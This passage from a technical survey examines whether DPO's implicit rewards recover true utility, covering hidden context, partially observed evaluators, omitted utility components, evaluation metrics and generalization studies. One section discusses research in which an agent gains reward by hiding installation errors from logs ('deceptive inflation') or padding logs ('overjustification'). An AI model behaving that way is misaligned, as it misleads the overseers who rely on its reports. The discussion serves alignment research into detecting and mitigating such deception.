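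The printed definition is stricter than the usual one because it requires a label that no other policy agrees with. No policy can meet this requirement if every possible policy is a candidate, so the theorem needs the usual definition. It also needs noise-free data, because a method like this could mistake reversals caused by noise for the views of another group.

Distributional preference learning is a simpler approach that keeps one model but gives each response a distribution of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit either a normal distribution or a set of probabilities over fixed utility levels, then calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the response itself explains. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels in Anthropic's data, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower r² for the combined labels revealed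 the hidden context even though the data did not record it.

They also tested these reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of the prompts. The version with fixed utility levels did so on 32.1% when they used its average score. When they instead scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

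This is useful evidence that the method finds disagreement, but the fitted distributions don't reliably measure how utilities vary. A win rate near 50% can mean a small gap or a wide spread of opinion, and with one label per person, telling them apart depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. A separate distribution for each response also doesn't show who holds which view. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that this matters when a system makes several decisions for the same people. If one group likes outcomes A and B and an equally large group likes only C, all three outcomes have the same distribution of utilities. But choosing A and then B benefits one group twice, while choosing B and then C benefits each group once.

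### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Sometimes the missing information is missing from the evaluator. A person may judge a software agent by its final report without seeing every command that it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this with three functions. G(s) is the true utility of everything that happened, s. O(s) is what the evaluator observes. B(s|o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to s after observing o. The evaluator then judges an observation by its believed utility,

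G_obs(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s),

and chooses between two observations with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the difference in G_obs. Lang and colleagues show that standard training recovers G_obs instead of G, up to a constant, and they extend the argument to DPO. Under the other conditions of the proof, implicit reward differences therefore equal differences in believed utility.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. With invented numbers, suppose that an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks that the agent skipped the installation with probability 0.9 and hid an error with probability 0.1:

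| What the agent did | Log | Utility | Believed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the installation | Empty | 0 | −0.3 |
| Failed and showed the error | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Failed and hid the error | Empty | −3 | −0.3 |

DPO's implicit reward is 1.7 higher for hiding the error than for showing it, although the utility of hiding it is 1 lower. DPO would rank the two correctly if the evaluator believed that an empty log meant a hidden error more than two thirds of the time. In simulations of a similar case, the trained agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

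*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines a policy's evaluation error as its average observed score minus its average true score. For an agent that always fails and hides the error, the evaluation error is −0.3 − (−3) = 2.7. Lang and colleagues consider the case where no policy has both the highest believed utility and the highest true utility. They prove that the policy with the highest believed utility must then differ from the truly best policy by making evaluators overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), by sacrificing true utility so that they underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. For example, an agent overjustifies when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

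Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes doesn't always solve the problem. In the table, the labels depend on the two empty-log cases only through the average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. Utilities of −1 for skipping and 6 for hiding an error give the same average and the same labels, but they would make hiding errors the best of the three behaviours. In general, the labels determine G only up to a constant and any change that leaves every such average the same. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the set of these changes that can arise from adding up rewards for individual states. It is zero in some of their examples and large in others.

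When the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered utility. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while training with the correct belief model found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

The main practical obstacle is that nobody knows an evaluator's full set of beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies the belief model by assuming that people form beliefs about features of what happened, such as whether an installation worked, and add up a reward for each feature. Researchers must still know the belief model, and they can again recover the utility only up to an ambiguity.

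*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a reward model that takes only the current observation as input, so it can't distinguish histories that end in the same observation. The paper replaces the observation with a belief about the hidden state, calculated from everything observed so far. This calculation uses a learned model of how the state changes, so errors in that model carry through to the beliefs and then to the estimated reward.

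### Components of utility that nobody scores

The judge that Mohsin and colleagues used for mathematical solutions didn't score how much a student learns from them, though people might also care about that. We can write the utility as U = S + T, where S is the scored part and T is the omitted part. ΔS and ΔT are the differences in S and T between two responses.

If the labels depend only on S, then under the conditions of the proof the implicit reward difference is ΔS. It absorbs no part of T, however strongly S and T are correlated. The correlation can still make the implicit reward look like a better measure of U than it is. Among the compared pairs, with each pair counted in both orders, the best linear prediction of ΔT from ΔS is bΔS, where

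b = E[ΔS ΔT] / E[(ΔS)²].

A plot of true utility differences against implicit reward differences would have a slope of 1 + b. But two solutions with equal scores have equal implicit rewards even if one teaches far more than the other.

Training can change T anyway. Suppose S and T are each 0 or 1. Under the reference policy, the pair (S, T) is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 0.4 each, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 0.1 each. At β = 1, the optimal policy for S raises the average of T from 0.50 to 0.64. The average rises only because responses with a high S usually have a high T under the reference policy. If S and T were negatively correlated under that policy, the same training would lower the average of T.

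The implicit reward does absorb part of T when people's labels reflect all of U but the policy can respond only to S. This could happen because the network can't represent T, or because the text doesn't show it. Suppose the policy's implicit reward difference must have the form wΔS. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

E[ σ(wΔS) ΔS ] = E[ σ(ΔS + ΔT) ΔS ].

This is a special case of an equation that Aouad and colleagues use for people with different utilities. For small differences, σ(z) is approximately ½ + z/4. Substituting this gives wE[(ΔS)²] = E[(ΔS)²] + E[ΔS ΔT], so w = 1 + b. The implicit reward therefore includes bΔS, the part of the omitted difference that is linearly predictable from the scored one.

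For larger differences, the unpredictable part of T also matters, because it acts as hidden context. Suppose that one response in every pair has a scored advantage of 1, and that T adds 1 to this advantage in some pairs and subtracts 1 in the others:

| Pairs in which T favours the same response as S | b | Average utility difference | Implicit reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
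| 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 25% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0% | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle rows, the implicit reward difference is smaller than the average utility difference because variation in T makes the labels less consistent. It can also be far from the utility difference for an individual pair. In the 75% row, the implicit reward difference is 1.30 for every pair, but the utility difference is 2 for three quarters of the pairs and zero for the rest.

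## Experiments in which the true utility is known

In an experiment, a researcher can choose the utility function, generate labels from it, train a policy on those labels, and compare the policy's implicit rewards with the chosen function. This tests the equality directly, whereas most published experiments test whether training improved the answers.

### What a full test has to report

The utility can be a table of numbers or the output of a reward model that the researcher treats as the truth. For each pair of responses, the researcher randomly labels the first as preferred with probability σ(ΔU), where ΔU is the first response's utility minus the second's. After training, a plot of implicit reward against utility should show a line of slope 1 for each prompt. The lines can have different intercepts because each prompt has its own additive constant.

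Many papers report only R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for. R² doesn't depend on the slope, so a policy whose implicit rewards are ten times the utilities still gets an R² of 1. It also stays high when the relation is curved. Suppose the test pairs have utility gaps of −4, −3 and so on up to 4, all equally common, and DPO recovers each gap separately:

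| How the labels arise | Recovered gap when the true gap is 1 | Recovered gap when the true gap is 4 | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry, twice as much noise | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% of labels flipped | 0.78 | 2.05 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Normal noise | 1.02 | 5.09 | 1.20 | 0.995 |
| Higher utility always wins, training stopped early | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.76 | 0.83 |

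In the third row, flipped labels cut the largest gap almost in half, yet R² is 0.98. In the last row, the implicit reward shows only which response is better, and R² is still 0.83.

The slope is the right test for DPO, but not for a method that learns the link function, such as the one Kallus proposes. That method recovers utility only up to a scale factor, so the test should be whether the ratios between gaps are correct.

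The regression should predict implicit reward from utility, because the researcher knows the utility exactly. Random errors in the implicit reward then lower R² but leave the expected slope at 1. If the regression predicts utility from implicit reward instead, errors with the same variance as the utility reduce the slope to 0.5.

Pooling responses to different prompts can make a good policy look bad or a bad one look good. Here are two invented policies, each tested on two solutions to an easy problem and two solutions to a hard one:

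| Solution | Utility | Implicit reward, policy 1 | Implicit reward, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, better solution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Easy problem, worse solution | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Hard problem, better solution | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hard problem, worse solution | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| R² over all four solutions | | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For policy 1, the difference in implicit reward between two solutions to the same problem exactly equals their difference in utility. Policy 2 gives every solution to a problem the same implicit reward, whether the solution is good or bad. Yet policy 2 has a much higher R² when all problems are pooled, because its implicit reward reflects how easy each problem is. Subtracting each problem's average from both implicit reward and utility before fitting the line fixes this. R² is then 1 for policy 1, and policy 2's implicit reward has no variation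 left to explain.

The test must also include responses not used in training, because a limited policy can fit every compared pair perfectly and still be wrong about other responses.

### The direct test on scored solutions

Mohsin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with the scores that a language model gave to mathematical solutions. They report that implicit reward rises linearly with score, with an R² of 0.97, and conclude that DPO recovers the utility up to a constant for each problem. They don't report the slope, the range of scores, the number of solutions, or whether the policy had been trained on those solutions.

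The slope matters especially here because the solution with the higher score won every training pair. With such labels, the implicit reward differences have no finite target. If they grow in proportion to the score differences, R² is 1 throughout training while the slope keeps rising. For a pair with the average score gap of 0.228, the slope would change with the loss as follows:

| Loss on the pair | 0.693 (start) | 0.586 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
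|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | 1 | 4.6 | 9.9 |

The slope passes through 1 as it rises during training, so even a measured slope of 1 could reflect when training stopped. To rule this out, one could train for longer and check that the slope stays at 1.

It is also unclear how the fit treats each problem's constant. The figure's caption describes a linear relation between each solution's implicit reward and score, and mentions no adjustment for the problem. But the scores vary a lot between problems. The average over all 3,600 original solutions is 0.658, and 1,247 of them score below 0.4, so the standard deviation is at least 0.19. Within a problem it is only about 0.10, judging from the average range of 0.295 among eight solutions. If each problem's constant offset its average score, as it does for policy 1 above, exact equivalence would give a pooled R² of only about 0.3. The comparisons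 don't determine these constants, and nothing in the training would make them equal across problems.

Noise in the scores makes 0.97 harder still to explain. When the judge scored the same solution repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.087. A policy can't predict this noise for a solution it has never seen. If the original scores were equally noisy, R² on unseen solutions could be at most

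1 − 0.087² / (variance of the scores).

This limit is about 0.3 for solutions to the same problem, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. It would be 0.88 for solutions pooled across problems if their scores had a standard deviation of 0.25. Reaching 0.97 would require a standard deviation of 0.5, which is possible only if half of the scores are 0 and the other half are 1.

The fit could exceed the limit if it used training solutions, because the same noisy scores determined which of them won. It could also exceed the limit if each point were an average over many solutions. For example, if R² is 0.3 for single solutions, averaging groups of 100 with similar scores raises it to about 0.98. Mohsin and colleagues also describe the result as showing that preference probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model with an R² above 0.97. This description would be consistent with averaging,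 because estimating a probability requires a group of comparisons.

Mohsin and colleagues also measured how closely each model's ranking of the eight solution strategies matched the judge's, which gives some idea of how well the policy ranks solutions to new problems. The rank correlation rose from 0.31–0.41 before training to 0.62–0.71 after the first stage. By comparison, an R² of 0.97 within each problem would imply a correlation of about 0.98. The comparison is imperfect, because the models' rankings may reflect probabilities instead of implicit rewards, and a second stage of training followed. Still, it suggests that the policy learned much, but far from all, of the judge's ranking.

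The 0.97 is therefore evidence of a roughly linear relation in whatever data the fit used. It doesn't show that the slope is 1 or that the relation holds within each problem, and by the calculation above it can't describe single scores of unseen solutions.

### Why better reasoning doesn't test the equality

The same paper reports the share of held-out problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over seven models and three problem sets. It was 23.7% before training, 24.6% after DPO with binary labels, and 29.7% after the continuous-utility method.

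These gains are compatible with almost any relation between implicit reward and utility. Take the responses A, B and C from the proof, with utilities 1, 0.4 and 0, reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β = 0.5. A policy whose implicit reward differences equal the utility differences gives A a probability of 0.56 and has an expected utility of 0.66. If those reward differences were three times as large, the policy would give A a probability of 0.95 and have an expected utility of 0.97. Both policies give A the highest probability, but the second has the higher expected utility even though it violates the equality. It has also moved further from the reference policy, which an accuracy score doesn't penalise.

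The method of Mohsin and colleagues also differs from binary DPO in its training data. They describe binary DPO as unable to compare two correct solutions or two incorrect ones. Their method can use such pairs, and it adds rewritten solutions. Its extra accuracy may come from this better choice of examples.

Another of their results supports that explanation. They divided the 450 training problems by the range of the eight scores. Their method raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points on the 263 problems with a range above 0.35, and by 6.2 points on the other 187. So the method helps more when the choice of strategy matters more. But a policy that learned only which strategy was best would show the same pattern, regardless of the sizes of its implicit reward differences.

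### A small policy with a known target

Won and colleagues ran a cleaner test with an energy-based model, here a policy that has one adjustable score for each of K possible responses and turns the scores into probabilities. Such a policy can represent any utility, so realizability holds by construction.

The reference policy's scores came from a normal distribution, and dividing them by a temperature τ gave the scores of a target policy, π\*. The target is more even than the reference when τ is above 1 and more concentrated when τ is below 1. The chosen responses came from the reference policy, and the rejected ones came from a third policy constructed to make the Bradley-Terry model hold exactly at β = 1. The utility is then log(π\*/π_ref).

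We can work through a case with two responses and τ = 4. If the reference scores are 1 and −1, the target scores are 0.25 and −0.25. The utility of the rare response is therefore 1.5 higher than that of the common one, and each way of defining the reward leads to a different policy:

| Policy | Common response | Rare response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Target | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Perfect fit with reward log(π/π_ref), as in DPO | 0.62 | 0.38 |
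| Perfect fit with reward log π | 0.18 | 0.82 |

In their first experiment, Won and colleagues trained with log π as the reward. They evaluated the result using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero only when the distributions are identical. The trained policy converged to the distribution proportional to π\*/π_ref, which is the last row in the example. This confirmed that the generated labels contained the intended utility.

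The next experiment compared DPO with four alternatives (SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO) on the same kind of data. DPO came closest to the target policy at every temperature tested, and at τ = 4 its distance from the target converged to zero. If the trained policy equals the target, its implicit reward differences must equal the utility differences, so this experiment tests reward-utility equivalence, and the result agrees with the proof.

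The Jensen-Shannon divergence is weaker evidence about rare responses. If a response has a probability of 0.0001 and its implicit reward is off by one unit at β = 1, the divergence rises by only about 0.00002. A plot of implicit reward against utility would show this error clearly. The comparison with other methods also favours DPO by design, since the data satisfy the condition under which DPO's reward is correct. ORPO and SimPO, for instance, don't use a reference policy, so there was no reason to expect them to reach this target.

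### Language models with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues tested their theory about limited policies and reward models on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and harmful answers. As the true reward, they used scores from a separate model trained to rate harmlessness. They compared the two-stage method with online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy during training. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

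To limit the policy, they froze the first half of the network's blocks, the repeated groups of layers that process the text. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and its output layer. An unlimited reward model was the true reward itself. The results match the predictions for limited classes:

| Reward model | Policy | Which method did better |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Half of the blocks frozen | Two-stage method |
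| Mostly frozen | Fully trainable | Online DPO |
| Mostly frozen | Half of the blocks frozen | Online DPO |

The first row is more informative because the two-stage method had the exact reward and only the policy was limited. Consistent with the theory, the two-stage method kept its advantage even though DPO could collect new comparisons.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues trained the weak reward model on the dataset's safety labels, which may be inconsistent with the model that supplied the true reward. If so, the two-stage method optimized the wrong reward as well as using a smaller network. We also can't infer from the frozen blocks how far the best policy still reachable is from the optimal one.

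In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues left both the reward and the policy unrestricted and multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 or 4. The larger the multiplier, the more clearly the two-stage method beat online DPO. This doesn't contradict the proof that both methods have the same optimum at every scale, because the proof assumes that training reaches the optimum. The experiment shows how hard the optimum is to reach. Larger reward gaps produce fewer reversals, so each label provides less information about the size of the gap. Shi and colleagues also show that, at larger scales, online DPO's training steps can deviate further from those that would improve the true objective.

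Another experiment compared DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model built from the same network, using between 1,000 and 9,000 labels. One set of labels recorded which answer was better overall, and another recorded which was safer. Both methods fitted at least 85% of their training labels, but the ordinary reward model learned more from small datasets. This agrees with the theory that a policy has a harder task than a reward model of the same size. However, the labels came from the dataset, so there was no known utility to check the size of the reward gaps against.

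The reported results of these experiments don't include a slope. Shi and colleagues had the policies and the true reward, so they could have plotted the implicit reward differences against the true ones. The plot would show whether freezing half of the blocks shrinks all the implicit reward differences, distorts particular ones, or hardly changes them.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, their correction for limited policies, on small problems with a fixed set of options and on language models. On the language models, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. This result supports AuxDPO as a training method but does not show that it recovers utility. In their three-response example with equally common pairs, a fit within the prompt gives a slope of 0.21 for DPO and 0.25 for AuxDPO, with an R² of 0.25 for both. A full test would easily detect that neither method recovers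 the utility, though AuxDPO produces the better policy.

### What simulated preferences can't show about people

When a simulation draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's most important assumption holds by construction. If the implicit reward then matches the true utility difference, this shows that the training procedure works and that the network can represent the utility. It is not evidence that people reverse their choices more often when the options are closer in utility.

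Real labellers' choices may not follow the utility gap as simulated labellers' choices do. If 99% of labellers choose an answer with no spelling mistake over one that has a mistake, DPO would recover a gap of 4.6. If one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, but only 73% of labellers know enough to notice and choose the safe answer, DPO would recover a gap of 1. In a simulation, the researcher would set the larger utility gap for the dangerous dose and the simulated labellers would almost always choose the safe answer, so this error can't appear unless the researcher already suspects it and adds it.

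*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares ordinary preference labels with cardinal feedback, which records how much better one response is than another. It finds that real data don't match the assumptions about preference strength in models like Bradley-Terry. In its opening example, one model wins on two of three prompts, but the other has much higher total utility because it corrects a critical medical error. Training on cardinal feedback also improved results on several measures of preference, and the paper attributes this to prioritizing the corrections that matter most.

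Simulations can still test specific departures from the model. A researcher can flip labels, vary the noise between groups of labellers, or hide part of the utility from the policy, then check whether the slope changes by the predicted amount. Finding out which of these departures occur in real datasets, and how large they are, requires measurements on people.

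## Measurements on models trained on human preferences

When people supply the labels, researchers can't plot implicit reward against utility. Instead, they measure held-out accuracy, the share of response pairs outside the training data in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. They often compare this with the accuracy of an explicit reward model, a separate network like the one in the first stage of RLHF, trained on the same labels.

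### What accuracy leaves open

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each implicit reward difference. Suppose every test pair has a utility gap of 1 and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A policy then predicts 73% of the labels correctly whether its implicit reward difference on every pair is 0.01, 1 or 3. No method can do better, because the other 27% of the labels randomly favor the response with lower utility. On a dataset with larger gaps, 73% would be a poor result. So neither a high nor a low accuracy shows whether the differences have the right size.

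Held-out loss and calibration, unlike accuracy, depend on the size of the implicit reward difference. In this example, the held-out loss is 0.582 for a difference of 1 and 0.855 for a difference of 3. To test calibration, one could collect all the test pairs with an implicit reward difference near 1 and check whether labellers chose the first response about 73% of the time. A policy with reward-utility equivalence would pass this check if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so failing would be evidence against equivalence or against that model. Passing wouldn't prove equivalence, because the collected pairs could be a mixture of larger and smaller utility gaps. Most published comparisons report accuracy rather than either of these measures.

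### New prompts and new responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each of three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. The training data came from one of three preference datasets. They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

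On the dataset they were trained on, explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Other datasets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. They changed the responses by keeping the same prompts and having a newer model write the answers, which GPT-4 labelled. The explicit reward model did better than the implicit reward in both cases.

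The lost accuracy also affected further training. Each reward model labeled new responses from a 2-billion-parameter policy, which was then trained on those labels for two rounds. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

*RMGAP*, a 2026 comparison, found a larger difference. Each test item has four responses in different styles and a prompt that suits one of them, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to teenagers. The Tulu 3 developers released both an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy with 8 billion parameters. In pairwise comparisons, the explicit model picked the suitable response 62.7% of the time and the policy's implicit reward 55.4%. The two DPO-trained policies in the main comparison ranked the suitable response first among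 the four in 30–31% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. The explicit reward models did so in 39–49% of cases.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses for this benchmark, so it measures whether a model can match a style to a request, which is only part of what people prefer. Although the result is new, the two DPO-trained policies it covers are older models, from 2023 and 2024.

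### Ranking by probability

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This measure doesn't use the reference policy, so it tests the policy's probabilities and not its implicit rewards.

Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one set of comparisons, four well-known models scored 40–42%, or 53–54% after a correction for length. The uncorrected scores can fall below 50% because people often choose the longer response, which usually has the lower probability.

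They also trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. In the run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tracked the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs.

A theorem in the paper explains why corrections are rare. Let c be the logarithm of the rejected response's reference probability divided by the chosen one's. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that record is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this gives:

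| Reference policy's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response | Implicit reward difference needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 47 | 4.7 | 0.009 |

Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 47 in another dataset, so log-ratios of that size are not unusual. A policy that exactly recovers a true utility gap of 1 still ranks the pair in the last row wrongly, so low ranking accuracy is compatible with perfect reward-utility equivalence. Chen, Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that the two accuracies differ and prefer theirs because a model generates text from its probabilities, not from the ratio.

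They also argue that training falls far short of its optimum. Using the proportion of raters who preferred each response, they calculated what a perfectly trained policy would achieve and got median values of 93–99% without the length correction. These values depend on how they treated unanimous votes. A unanimous vote implies infinite log-odds, so they replaced a proportion of 1 with a number slightly below 1. At β = 0.1, using 0.99 lets the ideal policy overturn a reference log-ratio of up to 46, while using 0.9 lets it overturn only 22. If few people rated each pair, unanimity is weak evidence that the true rate is close to 1, and part of the apparent shortfall may come from this choice.

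### Higher accuracy, worse answers

The same study compared a policy's ranking accuracy with the quality of its generated text, measured by win rate. Early in DPO training, both rose. Once the policy had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

*Ultra-DPO* (November 2026) reports the same pattern on Anthropic's dialogue data. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then declined. In a comparable run with an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout. When both methods were at the same small divergence, DPO had the higher win rate.

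The decline is stronger evidence about utility than any accuracy figure. If the implicit reward differences were k times the utility differences for every response, raising k would always move probability towards responses with higher utility, as tripling the differences did for responses A, B and C. The win rate against the reference policy would also rise with k, because it is an average of an increasing function of utility.

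A policy that only exaggerates the utility gaps can't get worse as it moves away from the reference. If a policy's win rate falls as it moves away, the implicit rewards of the responses it now generates are not a multiple of the judge's utility. The judge's preferences may differ from those of the people who labelled the training data. Otherwise, the policy must be assigning high implicit rewards to bad responses that the held-out pairs don't include, which can happen when the comparisons lack coverage.

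### Reliance on surface wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the lost accuracy to how a language model computes probabilities. At each step, the network turns the text so far into a hidden representation h, a list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning. It scores each possible next token v with the dot product u_v · h, where u_v is a separate list of numbers for that token. An explicit reward model computes h for the complete response and takes its dot product with a single list u to get the reward.

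Their argument is simplest for responses of one token. Suppose the training data rank "Yes" above "No", and training changes only the lists u_v and u, not the hidden representations. A DPO step raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". It leaves the lists for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged, so the implicit reward difference between those two stays at zero, however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen tokens therefore stays at 50%. The explicit reward model can do better if its hidden representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes", because the same training then raises the reward for both.

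In longer responses, training can move the implicit rewards of paraphrases in the wrong direction. When training raises the probability of a word in the chosen response, the alternatives to that word become less likely. A paraphrase of the chosen response has similar hidden representations but uses some of those alternatives, so its implicit reward can fall. The implicit reward of a paraphrase of the rejected response can rise for the opposite reason.

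The controlled test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree, which were always preferred, and four that disagree. They trained four small language models on these pairs as both explicit and implicit reward models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate.

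An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing and means that nearly every difference had the wrong sign. Reward-utility equivalence would require a paraphrase with the same utility to have the same implicit reward. The test is deliberately extreme, because the whole dataset contains only eight responses. With more varied training data, the effect was smaller. These are average accuracies over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

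| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
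| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on the paraphrases and translations, as the argument implies. They also did better on ordinary chat pairs, where Lin and colleagues had found little difference. But the implicit reward scored almost 10 points higher when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Reliance on wording doesn't explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave it unexplained. Their results therefore don't support a general rule that explicit reward models do better on unfamiliar data.

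They also tested two other differences between the models. The implicit reward uses the hidden representation at every token, so they trained explicit models that did the same. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, so they trained implicit models without a reference policy. Neither change explained the difference in accuracy.

### Judging and producing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* offers another explanation, based on the idea that judging a response is often easier than producing one. Under its hypothesis, neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, so if the reward is simple, a reward model can learn it from limited preference data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

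The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and the Pythia models. Both methods used the DPO loss, so that only the training data differed. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. Online DPO generated 25 summaries per post and trained on the best and worst of them according to an explicit reward model, which had learned from the same human comparisons. For ordinary summaries, GPT-4o then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. For two-word summaries, where no human comparisons existed, GPT-4o supplied the training comparisons as well as the reference summaries:

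| Task and measure | Offline DPO | Online DPO, starting from the offline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| Two-word summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Overlap with a hidden reference summary: ROUGE-L score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The last two rows test the hypothesis with tasks in which judging a summary is about as hard as writing one. In one task, the summary is only two words long, so writing it requires almost no planning. In the other, the summary is scored by ROUGE-L, which counts the words it shares, in order, with a reference summary. A judge who knew the reference could copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing. The advantage of online training nearly or completely vanished in both cases, as the hypothesis predicts.

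In another test, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as one of the same size, and a larger one gave no clear improvement. This supports the claim that judging summaries is comparatively simple. The results on two-word summaries and ROUGE-L are less decisive because both tasks also changed the labels and the room for improvement.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also applies the hypothesis to the rewards themselves. For the smaller model, the likelihood of held-out labels was 0.526 under DPO's implicit reward, 0.567 under an implicit reward without a reference policy, and 0.593 under the explicit reward model. Unlike accuracy, likelihood depends on the size of the reward differences, so DPO's low value could reflect wrong orderings, differences that are too small, or both.

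Razin and colleagues dispute this part of the explanation. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes in new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. However, the policy used to compute the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

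Their theorem shows why this is possible. A policy needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β) to put every correct answer δ above every incorrect one. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct route with probability 10⁻²⁰, the trained policy still almost never finds one.

The two results are compatible if the difficulty depends on how often the reference policy succeeds. A policy with the right implicit rewards must favour early tokens that make a good ending more likely, as in the two-token example from Shi and colleagues. When the reference policy's probability of success is as low as 10⁻²⁰, this adjustment is negligible until the last few tokens, so the policy needs to do little more than check the finished answer. The reference policy often produces good summaries, so in summarization the adjustment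 matters from the first word. The Hamiltonian test shows that a policy can judge answers it cannot produce, but it does not show that judging through probabilities is always as easy as judging with a separate network.

### What practical uses require

Despite these weaknesses, implicit rewards can be useful, because most applications don't need them to equal utility differences. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a policy's own implicit rewards to train it further. The method, DICE, generates 16 responses to each prompt, labels the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and trains on these pairs together with some of the original data. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for one model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for another.

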